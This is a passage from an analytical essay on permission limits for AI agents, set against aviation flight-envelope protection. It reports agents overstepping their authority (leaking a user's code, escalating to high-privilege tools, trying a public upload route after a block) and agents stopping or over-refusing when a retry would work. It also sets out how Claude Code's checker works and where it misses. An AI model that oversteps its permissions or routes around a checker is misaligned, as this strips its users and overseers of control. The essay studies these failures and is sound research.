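| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the benchmark's measure of overreach but hardly changed how often the agent eventually used a high-privilege tool. It typically tried each low-privilege tool once, received three errors and then escalated, which the benchmark doesn't count as overreach. Adding the instruction made the agent retry more often. Labels in the same format that gave irrelevant information, such as a tool's response time, did not significantly reduce overreach for any model, so the agents were responding to the information about privilege.

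Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem. Without any help, it overreached in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it also completed only 19.9% of them. It usually tried each low-privilege tool once, reported the three errors and stopped, although a second attempt would have worked. This behaviour is nearly perfect by the benchmark's main measure and may be just what an office user wants, but an agent trying to restore a hospital's computer system would do harm by giving up so early.

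Three of the same researchers want the permission system itself to account for the drawbacks of giving an agent more power. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe a coding assistant with a common type of access token for the software platform GitHub. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools on every project the user can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one project, the assistant needs only two read-only tools.

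Under *elastic least privilege*, the agent would start with a small set of permissions and lease others for a limited time, drawing on a budget that refills. The suggested weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A lease also uses more of the budget as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as reading untrusted material, holding private data and being able to send data out. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of these three properties and 3 with two, and the agent cannot add the third, however large its budget. The agent can see how much of the budget each lease would use and can return permissions early to conserve it.

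The researchers have not yet tested the scheme, and emergencies look like a hard case for it. An agent may suddenly need several powerful permissions after earlier requests have raised the price. Permissions outside the limits the owner set in advance remain unavailable at any price.

### Acting beyond what the user authorised

An agent can also overstep by doing something the user did not ask for, when no software rule stops it. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases of this and expanded them into AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent posts the user's sensitive code in a forum reply and then reports the correct fix. An evaluation that checked only whether the agent solved the problem would count this as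 a success.

The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. The overall rate was nearly the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6%), so defences against attackers alone would miss much of the problem.

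Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing the task, and in 21.6% of runs in which they did not. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area. Asking may not have caused the difference, because the agents themselves decided when to ask. They may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easy to notice, and they might have respected those limits without asking.

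The simulated user answered whenever an agent asked and never granted extra authority. The experiment therefore did not test cases where the user is asleep when the request arrives, or where the user would be right to approve an exception.

### When the permitted route fails

Every ToolPrivBench scenario includes a sufficient low-privilege tool, and every AuthorizationBench task can be completed within the user's instructions. This lets the researchers classify an overreach as needless, but neither benchmark tests cases where only breaking a limit would work. An equivalent test for the drone with the dead motor would always put a marked landing pad within reach, so it could show that the drone lands on lawns unnecessarily, but not how many crashes result from restricting it to marked pads.

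*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how much restrictions reduce an agent's performance. Its Boundary-Bench tests 12 models on 89 command-line tasks at three levels of restriction. The agent has full control of the machine at the loosest level and runs as an ordinary user at the middle level. At the strictest level, it still runs as an ordinary user but can reach only 205 listed internet domains and change files in only a few folders. Every model's task completion rate was lower at the strictest level, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points.

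The strictest rules left no permitted solution for seven of the 89 tasks, so every agent was certain to fail them. The other 82 tasks had a permitted solution, but agents did not always find it.

| Outcome on the 82 solvable tasks | Full control | Ordinary user | Strictest rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
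| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The agents rarely gave up when the usual method failed. Instead they built workarounds, such as compiling a missing program from its source code. The researchers also ran one model on two tasks, 100 times each with full control and 100 times each under the strictest rules. Under the strictest rules, the typical cost of a run roughly tripled on both tasks, while the success rate stayed at about 84% on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. These rules also blocked the standard solution to 32 of the solvable tasks, and successful runs on those tasks took 36% longer than with full control. A delay of that size could decide the outcome of an emergency, though it hardly matters to a programmer.

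Part of the loss may have arisen because nobody told the agents the rules, so each limit looked like an ordinary software error. Progent and Sapien return a reason when they block a call, which may keep an agent from repeating it. Boundary-Bench also measures only the loss from the restrictions and doesn't test whether they prevented any harm.

Other tests include goals that the agent cannot reach, but they treat stopping as the right response. In some tasks in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a necessary tool is broken and has no substitute, and the agent should halt and report the failure. That is reasonable when the task is sending an email, but the same scoring would reward the wrong behaviour where halting is itself dangerous, as it is for an aircraft.

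Agents are also poor at recognising that they cannot proceed. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents facing a permanent barrier found evidence of it early but kept trying. Giving them a tool for handing the problem to a person reduced further calls by about one to four on average, and one model used it in only 19.7% of such runs. Encouraging agents to use the tool risked making them hand over faults they could have fixed themselves.

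A handover also requires someone to be available to take over. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes an emergency override that only human operators can use, and they must sign each request. This stops an agent from inventing an emergency to gain power, but it also leaves the agent restricted until an operator responds.

*AIR* (2026) tests agents that respond to incidents, varying their instructions but not their access. An agent controlling a physical body repaired 92.3% of incidents with written recovery steps and 81.0% when it had to work out the recovery itself. For an agent operating a computer, the rates were 97.7% with written steps and 76.6% without. Both agents took roughly 30% longer without the steps. These results favour fixed responses, but only for incidents that someone had anticipated well enough to write the steps. The comparison excludes coding agents because many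 of their incidents, such as destroyed files, cannot be reliably reversed.

None of these studies puts an agent in charge of an emergency, removes some of its access and measures the resulting harm. Before deployment, though, a company could replay its written outage procedures using only its agent's permissions and see which steps fail. Davidovich and colleagues did something similar in Boundary-Bench, replaying each task's known solution under the strictest rules before testing any agent. Among the solvable tasks, the 32 whose known solution failed under those rules accounted for 83.5% of the extra failures. The company's replay would miss any emergency that has no written procedure.

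## How permission systems work in everyday use

A permission gate in a commercial product has to handle whatever users ask for, not just tasks chosen by a benchmark designer. The best-documented example is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software and running commands on a programmer's computer. Most of the figures about it come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

Claude Code originally asked the user before running most commands. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which an automated checker replaces most of those prompts (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

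### The path of an action

Anthropic's *permission modes* describes the fixed sequence of steps that every action goes through in auto mode. The first step that applies decides the outcome. The software starts with written rules, where a user might allow the project's test command and forbid any command that publishes code. It then approves read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder, except for some protected files. Programmers can review those edits later in their version-control system. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to the checker.

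The checker is a second language model that works in two stages, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, reasoning step by step before deciding. The checker treats anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code) does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them from a shared server.

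The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but none of the agent's explanations and little of the data its tools return. This stops the agent from trying to persuade the checker, and it keeps instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page away from the checker. However, it also withholds evidence. If a server log shows that a disk is about to fill up, the agent can read the log, but the checker receives that information only if the user mentions it or someone has set up software to pass it on.

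### After a refusal

When the checker refuses an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer route without trying to bypass the block. In most sessions the reason is just the name of the rule. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The checker refused, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

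After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the software goes back to asking the user. Some runs, such as a job that starts automatically overnight, have no user to ask. The software used to end such a run at either threshold. Anthropic says it now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working.

Anthropic argues that this makes false blocks "survivable", because the agent typically needs only one retry after each. That is true only if the agent has another way to do the task. When an agent is trying to stop a faulty service, every effective action may be on the blocked list, and retrying then wastes time.

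An agent that tries another method after a refusal can seem to be disobeying the user. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permissions. One had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The user could not tell whether its new method respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user who stops an agent from opening a password file may want only that file left alone, or may want the agent to avoid anything that needs the password. In an emergency, ruling out a whole approach may leave the agent no way to help, while refusing one action leaves it other options.

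### How people answer prompts

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they examine a plan more closely than a single command. They may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

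Many users write rules that remove most of the restriction. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same permission. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode with no prompts. Auto mode sets the broad rules aside and sends those commands to the checker, so for many people it is more restrictive than their previous settings.

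Independent surveys found similar habits, though some respondents may not have admitted to them. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful checking defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

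Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. The figure was 70% among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among those who reported no such awareness. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it if heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Both surveys relied on volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

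Some permission prompts don't give users enough information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 reports, the prompt was uninformative in 31, and some reports involved both. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

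### People and the checker on the same commands

Anthropic measured the effect of this inattention in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about how they answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases, while the checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The following breakdown is inferred from Anthropic's totals.

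| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A person reviewing everything the checker allowed would have caught only six more commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's refusal rate stayed the same.

The testers had less to lose than most programmers because they were not working on their own projects. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so a checker that refused everything would have scored 100%. The experiment is good evidence that tired people approve dangerous commands, but it does not show whether people or the checker would be better at recognising a necessary drastic action.

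### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a company's live database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

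Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill, caution or type of work. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If users followed that advice, manual sessions would have had more opportunities for serious harm.

The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the monitoring flagged. Suppose that serious harm occurs in 10 of every 10,000 sessions in both modes, and the monitoring flags all 10. If it flags 160 manual sessions and 400 auto-mode sessions per 10,000, the harm rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.5%, even though the two modes are equally safe. The real difference could be smaller or larger than the one in Anthropic's figures. The grading also covered only harmful actions that agents took, not harm that a refused action would have prevented.

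### Error rates and emergencies

In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic's engineers measured how often the checker blocked acceptable actions and how often it allowed unacceptable ones. They tested it on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from the company's own staff, 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak confidential data. The table shows the error rates Anthropic reported for the fast filter alone and for both stages together.

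| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false blocks but let more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Anthropic has since given the checker more information about its surroundings, which reduced the share of artificial attacks it missed from 12% to 7% in tests with the safety company Apollo Research.

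At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent meets one wrong refusal in every 250 harmless actions on average, which most programmers can tolerate. But nobody can infer from this figure how often the checker would block the right action in an emergency. If a share $q$ of all legitimate actions are emergency measures, the overall false-block rate is

$$f = (1-q)\,f_{\text{routine}} + q\,f_{\text{emergency}}.$$

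Suppose that one legitimate action in 10,000 is an emergency measure and the checker blocks all of these measures. The overall share of legitimate actions it blocks then rises only from 0.40% to 0.41%, and a test on routine work would not detect the difference.

The checker probably blocks needed actions more often in emergencies. By default it blocks releases to live systems, switching live features on or off, changes to the DNS records that direct internet traffic, and the removal of machines from a cluster. An agent should rarely do any of these unasked, but during an outage engineers routinely use these actions to restore the last working version, turn off a faulty feature, redirect traffic or remove broken machines.

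Suppose an agent working overnight on a shop's website discovers that a new feature is charging customers twice. Turning the feature off would stop the harm, but the permission checker blocks the change because nobody has asked for it and the checker does not receive the payment log that shows the problem. An engineer who is awake can authorise the change by naming it exactly. If the engineer is asleep, the shop keeps overcharging people until morning. Even staff on duty can fall behind when one fault triggers many requests at once, as Waymo's did when its robotaxis needed confirmations during a power cut.

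The software also refuses any action if the checker returns no verdict, for instance because the request timed out. The agent can usually try again in routine work, but a network fault that causes an emergency might also cut off the checker.

Anthropic's evaluation could have counted such a refusal as a success, because the engineers took their examples of overreach from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. If those examples included an unrequested action that would have prevented an accident, blocking it would have improved the checker's score.

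### Rules that users write in advance

The shop's owner could avoid the midnight refusal by writing a rule beforehand that lets the agent switch off faulty features. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people's own rules protect them, using everyday tasks instead of emergencies. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass nobody had requested.

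One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. Members of the third group first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
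|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model reviews first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person writes rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The group that wrote rules had the weakest protection. The difference from the first group was statistically significant, but the difference from the second was not after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

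All the private-data actions in the simulated day were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without any loss. Participants could not know this when they wrote their rules, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". Someone writing rules for an unforeseen emergency has the same difficulty. Choosing "ask" lets the user approve an exception, but their safety then depends on the answer they give later.

Participants in the first group stopped about 60% of overreaching actions, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. The two rates are not directly comparable because the actions differed and Yan's participants only had to supervise, saw at most 18 prompts, and read a plain-language description of each action. Still, the gap suggests that people can review requests much better when the requests are few and easy to understand. Yan's participants had no real money or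 data at stake, and more specific rules might have worked better than four broad categories.

### What users complain about

User complaints provide evidence about permissions from outside companies and laboratories. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts. They used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of agents handling a task in ways the user did not expect, and sorted these into 23 categories. Agents took consequential actions without asking in 4.2% of the descriptions and asked needlessly in 1.2%.

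Posts about agents asking too little outnumber posts about agents asking too much by three to one, but this ratio probably understates how often agents ask needless questions. People tend to post about experiences that are unusual, frustrating or harmful, so they are more likely to report a deleted database than an unnecessary question. In a follow-up study with 73 experienced users, participants gave needless asking an average severity of 1.9 out of 5, one of the lowest scores.

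Another bias works in the opposite direction, because users cannot complain about an action they never discovered, and participants considered acting without permission severe but hard to notice. Nobody knows which bias is stronger. Across the 23 categories, a failure's share of the Reddit descriptions had almost no correlation (0.03) with the share of participants who had experienced it. Mittal and colleagues therefore use the posts to identify kinds of failure rather than to estimate how common each one is.

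Errors by the language model that sorted the cases matter less. When checked against human labels, it found at least 62% of the cases in every category. Even if it missed 38% of the needless questions and none of the unauthorised actions, there would still be about twice as many unauthorised actions as needless questions.

The taxonomy has no category for false blocks. If a permission gate stops an agent from doing something useful, the user may see only an unfinished task and blame the agent, or may never learn that the action would have helped. To compare the harm from too much freedom with the harm from too little, researchers would have to count both in the same sessions, including sessions that nobody complained about. AuthorizationBench counted only how often agents exceeded their authority.

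## What aviation shows about limits on pilots

Airliners carry recorders, and after an accident independent agencies analyse them and publish their findings. Investigators can therefore see both the harm a restriction prevented and the harm it caused, sometimes on the same flight. Software that limits airline pilots also has a far longer record than any restriction on an AI system. The Airbus A320 introduced this software in 1988, and jets of its generation had completed more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026).

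### How the software limits a pilot

In older aircraft, cables or hydraulic lines connect the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilot moves a sidestick and computers work out how to move the surfaces. Engineers can program these computers to block some of the pilot's commands, as they do in flight-envelope protection. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214 US Airways Flight 1549, N106US*, an accident study by the US aviation regulator, the A320's computers limit how steeply the aircraft banks, how much load a manoeuvre puts on it, and its *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

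An aircraft that slows down has to raise its nose to stay up, which increases the angle of attack. If the angle grows too large, the wing *stalls* and loses much of its lift. The A320's protection starts at a threshold below the stall angle. Beyond it, the stick's position sets the angle directly, and pulling the stick all the way back gives the largest angle the computers allow. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft returns to the threshold. A frightened pilot can therefore pull as hard as possible without stalling. The computers act as a shield that replaces an unsafe command with a nearby safe one.

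The protections can also switch off. In *normal law*, the usual mode, all of them work. In *alternate law* only some do, and in *direct law* none do. The computers move to a lower mode when they lose power or reliable data, which returns authority to the pilot, but the delivery drone with the dead motor has no lower mode to move to.

Manufacturers disagree about how firm the limits should be. On Airbus aircraft, a pilot in normal law cannot exceed them. On the Boeing 777 and 787, the controls resist a pilot who approaches a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it.

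### Where the comparison with AI fails

The software in an aircraft limits a trained human, who can feel the aircraft drop, look at the horizon and compare several sets of instruments. A learning agent behind a shield often relies on the same sensors as the shield, so one false reading can mislead both. If pilots cope well with a faulty limit, that is only weak evidence that an AI agent would.

Aircraft limits are also narrow. They block only the last few degrees of angle of attack before a stall, where pilots almost never want to be, and a stall is dangerous on nearly every flight for the same physical reasons. The drone's rule forbids landing on almost all the ground in a city, although the danger of landing there depends on what is below. The danger of a software agent's actions also depends on context, since deleting a folder can be routine cleanup or a disaster. Aviation is therefore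 a better guide to how limits fail than to how often an AI system's limits would fail.

### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Airbus sorts commercial jets into four generations. Generation 3, from 1980, brought electronic displays and warnings of nearby terrain, and generation 4 added fly-by-wire control with envelope protection. The table gives accidents per million flights, averaged over the ten years to 2025. A *hull loss* is an aircraft destroyed or too expensive to repair.

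| Type of accident | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal, all causes | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Fatal, leaving out those that killed only people on the ground | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Hull loss, all causes | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Fatal, loss of control in flight | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Envelope protection should mainly prevent loss of control. Since 1958, generation 4's rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents has been 91% below generation 3's. The zero for generation 4 in the table is unlikely to be luck. Generation 4 jets made about 21 million flights in 2025. If they made 150 million over the decade, they would have had nine fatal loss-of-control accidents at generation 3's rate, and the chance of none would be about one in 8,000.

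Envelope protection may not explain the whole gap, because newer jets differ from older ones in many other ways, and Airbus also credits regulation, safety culture and training. Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, offer a rough check because stall protection does little to prevent them. The rate of fatal excursions is 60% lower for generation 4 than for generation 3. If the other improvements also cut fatal loss-of-control accidents by 60%, the rate of those accidents would have fallen to 40% of its old level without the protections. The protections would then account for the further fall from 40% to 9%, a cut of about three-quarters. Their true effect could be larger, because Airbus attributes part of the runway improvement to technology designed to prevent excursions.

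The gap in fatal accidents of all kinds is weaker evidence. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft. In one, an airliner and a military helicopter collided, and in another a cargo jet veered off the runway and killed two people in a vehicle. Limits on the angle of attack would hardly have prevented either. Hull losses exaggerate the gap because an old aircraft is worth less, so its owner may scrap it after damage that would be worth repairing on a new one.

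Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4's flights in 2025. It left out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, also a generation 4 aircraft, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would raise generation 4's fatal rate by a little under 0.01. Airbus also places the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software acting on a false angle-of-attack reading repeatedly pushed the nose down. The placement is defensible because the MAX lacks full fly-by-wire control, but it means that the deadliest failures of a closely related kind of automation are counted under generation 3.

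The loss-of-control category has a similar gap, because it excludes accidents that result mainly from a system failure. If a faulty sensor caused the protections to crash an aircraft, the accident might not appear in the 91% figure, although it would count in the total. Generation 4 also mixes Airbus' hard limits with Boeing's softer ones, so the figures cannot show which design works better.

Accident tables also omit flights on which a protection worked. In July 2012, the speed of an Air France A321 approaching Paris dropped without the crew noticing, and the angle-of-attack protection came on. The French investigators' report, *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (BEA, 2014), records no damage. Nobody can say whether the crew would have noticed in time without the protection.

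### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

US fighter jets have a system called Auto GCAS that goes further and briefly takes over the flying. AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop it, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives a higher count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s.

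Auto GCAS combines satellite positioning with a digital terrain map. According to AFRL, it compares the map with the aircraft's projected path and pulls the aircraft up at the last instant before a collision becomes unavoidable. Pilots fly into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted, fixated on a target, or unconscious after a hard turn has drained the blood from their heads. In two cases over a Nevada training range, the system took over from unconscious pilots at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft.

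These rescues are unusually good evidence of what a restriction prevented, because an unconscious pilot heading for the ground would have done nothing. Investigators usually have to guess what a pilot would have done without the software. The total number of rescues is less informative without knowing how many flights there were or how often the system pulled up needlessly. The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16's ground collisions, but this is an estimate of what the system can do, not a measured fall in deaths.

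The system succeeds partly because it rarely acts. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Fighter pilots may need to fly very low and fast, and a system that pulled up early would interfere with their job and might expose the aircraft to an enemy. Recovery-based shields for learning agents follow the same principle of intervening only when necessary.

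The fighter's rule is also almost always right, because a pilot hardly ever intends to hit the ground. The drone's rule is not as reliably right, because a drone has to come down somewhere after a motor failure.

### US Airways flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an A320 with 155 people on board took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York and hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet. Both engines lost nearly all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later, the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the aircraft on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US investigator, published its accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*, in 2010.

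The first officer started the three-page checklist for the failure of both engines. Airbus had designed it for failures above 20,000 feet, where a crew has much more time. He spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too damaged to restart. The crew completed about a third of the checklist and never reached the part about landing on water.

They also never reached the instruction to start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that drives a generator, but the captain had already started it right after the bird strike. The NTSB concluded that starting it kept the aircraft in normal law, which protects against a stall. The FAA partly credits the main engines, which were still turning.

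Starting the unit early was a modest departure from the checklist, since the step was already on it and taking it sooner put nobody at risk. But a system that could only follow the checklist in order would not have reached that step in time. The NTSB responded by recommending a checklist for engine failures at low altitude, and guidelines that would make designers consider the order of critical steps. It also wanted checklists to include instructions for skipping ahead, for example to a later step if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet.

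Choosing the river required judgement that no checklist could have replaced. In simulations, the aircraft reached a runway only if the pilot turned towards it immediately after the bird strike. Investigators then simulated one flight with a 35-second delay, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand what has happened, and the aircraft did not reach a runway. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river had given the people on board the best chance of survival.

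Near the water, the protections limited what the captain could do. He intended to keep a safe margin above the stall, but over the last 200 feet the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the minimum speed for that margin. The NTSB attributed this partly to stress and workload. The spoken low-speed warning probably did not sound because ground-proximity alerts took priority. The angle-of-attack protection came on at 150 feet. In the last 50 feet, the captain pulled the stick fully back to raise the nose and soften the landing, but the computers damped his command.

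The aircraft hit the water at an angle of attack of between 13 and 14 degrees, below the maximum of 17.5 for its weight and configuration. The FAA states that the protection "inhibited the flare", the raising of the nose just before touchdown. The aircraft was sinking at 13 feet per second, while the designers had assumed 3.5 when they certified it for landing on water. The impact damaged the rear of the fuselage, water came in, and the passengers could not use the rear exits. Five people were seriously injured.

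The unused 3.5 degrees do not show that the captain would have landed more softly without the software, so they are not clear evidence of a false block. The NTSB found that the aircraft gave the best performance available for its weight and configuration, and that the protections let him pull fully back with no risk of a stall. In an unprotected aircraft, he would have had to find the edge of the stall himself, without engines and with alarms sounding, over water where he had few clues to his height. When pilots tried to meet Airbus' targets for landing on water in a simulator, they succeeded once in 12 attempts, even though they knew the failure was coming. The NTSB attributed the difficulty in raising the nose to the low speed, which had also activated the protection.

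Airbus had not taught pilots that the computers might weaken a nose-up command in this mode. The NTSB asked the FAA to require airlines that fly Airbus aircraft to teach this, but it did not ask Airbus to remove the damping. A pilot who knows about the damping has a reason to keep the speed up during descent. Like the untrained pilots, the command-line agents in Boundary-Bench had not been told which limits they would meet.

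### Qantas flight 72

The protections on flight 1549 worked from correct measurements, but those on an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 worked from false ones. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send brief false values, or spikes, to the flight-control computers. Two minutes later the computers pushed the nose down hard enough to throw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011).

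Engineers had planned for a faulty unit. The computers compared three measurements of the angle of attack and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead. This worked for a single spike but failed when a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers went back to using live data. They then reacted to a false angle of attack.

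The captain, who had 13,592 hours of flying experience, pulled back on the stick at once. The aircraft did not respond for about two seconds and dropped 150 feet. It then responded normally, because the false command had ended, and he climbed back to the assigned height after losing 690 feet in all. Less than three minutes later it happened again, more gently. The aircraft again did not respond to the stick for at least two seconds, and it lost 400 feet.

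Just after the second dive, the system dropped into alternate law and stayed there for the rest of the flight. The crew could not know that the danger had passed. Contradictory warnings of a stall and of excessive speed kept sounding, and the list of faults on the screen scrolled too fast to use. The captain compared his instruments with the first officer's display and the standby set, concluded that his own were unreliable, and flew by hand using the standby set. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive, according to the ATSB.

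The ATSB found no other case of this flaw changing an aircraft's path in more than 28 million flight hours. Before the aircraft entered service, engineers reviewed the design, analysed its safety and tested it in simulations, but did not find the flaw. The ATSB judged the flaw very unlikely to cause anything worse than it did on this flight, and judged that it occurred no more often than certification rules allow. Within weeks, regulators ordered airlines to adopt a procedure for handling a similar fault, and Airbus later redesigned the calculation.

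### Lufthansa flight 1829

Six years later, the crew of another Airbus faced a persistent false reading. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 carrying 109 people was climbing out of Bilbao, Spain, when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position at about 19,500 feet, in air at −35°C. The *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs what followed.

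The sensors stuck at an angle that was normal for that stage of the climb, so the protection did not come on at first. However, it comes on at a smaller angle as an aircraft flies faster. The A321 accelerated until the threshold was 4.2 degrees, while the stuck sensors still read 4.5. When the co-pilot noticed something odd about the speed display and switched off the autopilot, the protection took effect and lowered the nose. He pulled the stick as much as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute.

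The commander took over about 45 seconds after the autopilot switched off. He pulled the stick fully back and levelled out at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet below where the descent had started. Meanwhile the computers had compared the three sensors and rejected the only working one because it disagreed with the other two. Majority voting protects against one bad sensor, but when two fail in the same way, it rejects the good one. An AI agent's shield would have the same weakness if it checked its sensors by majority vote.

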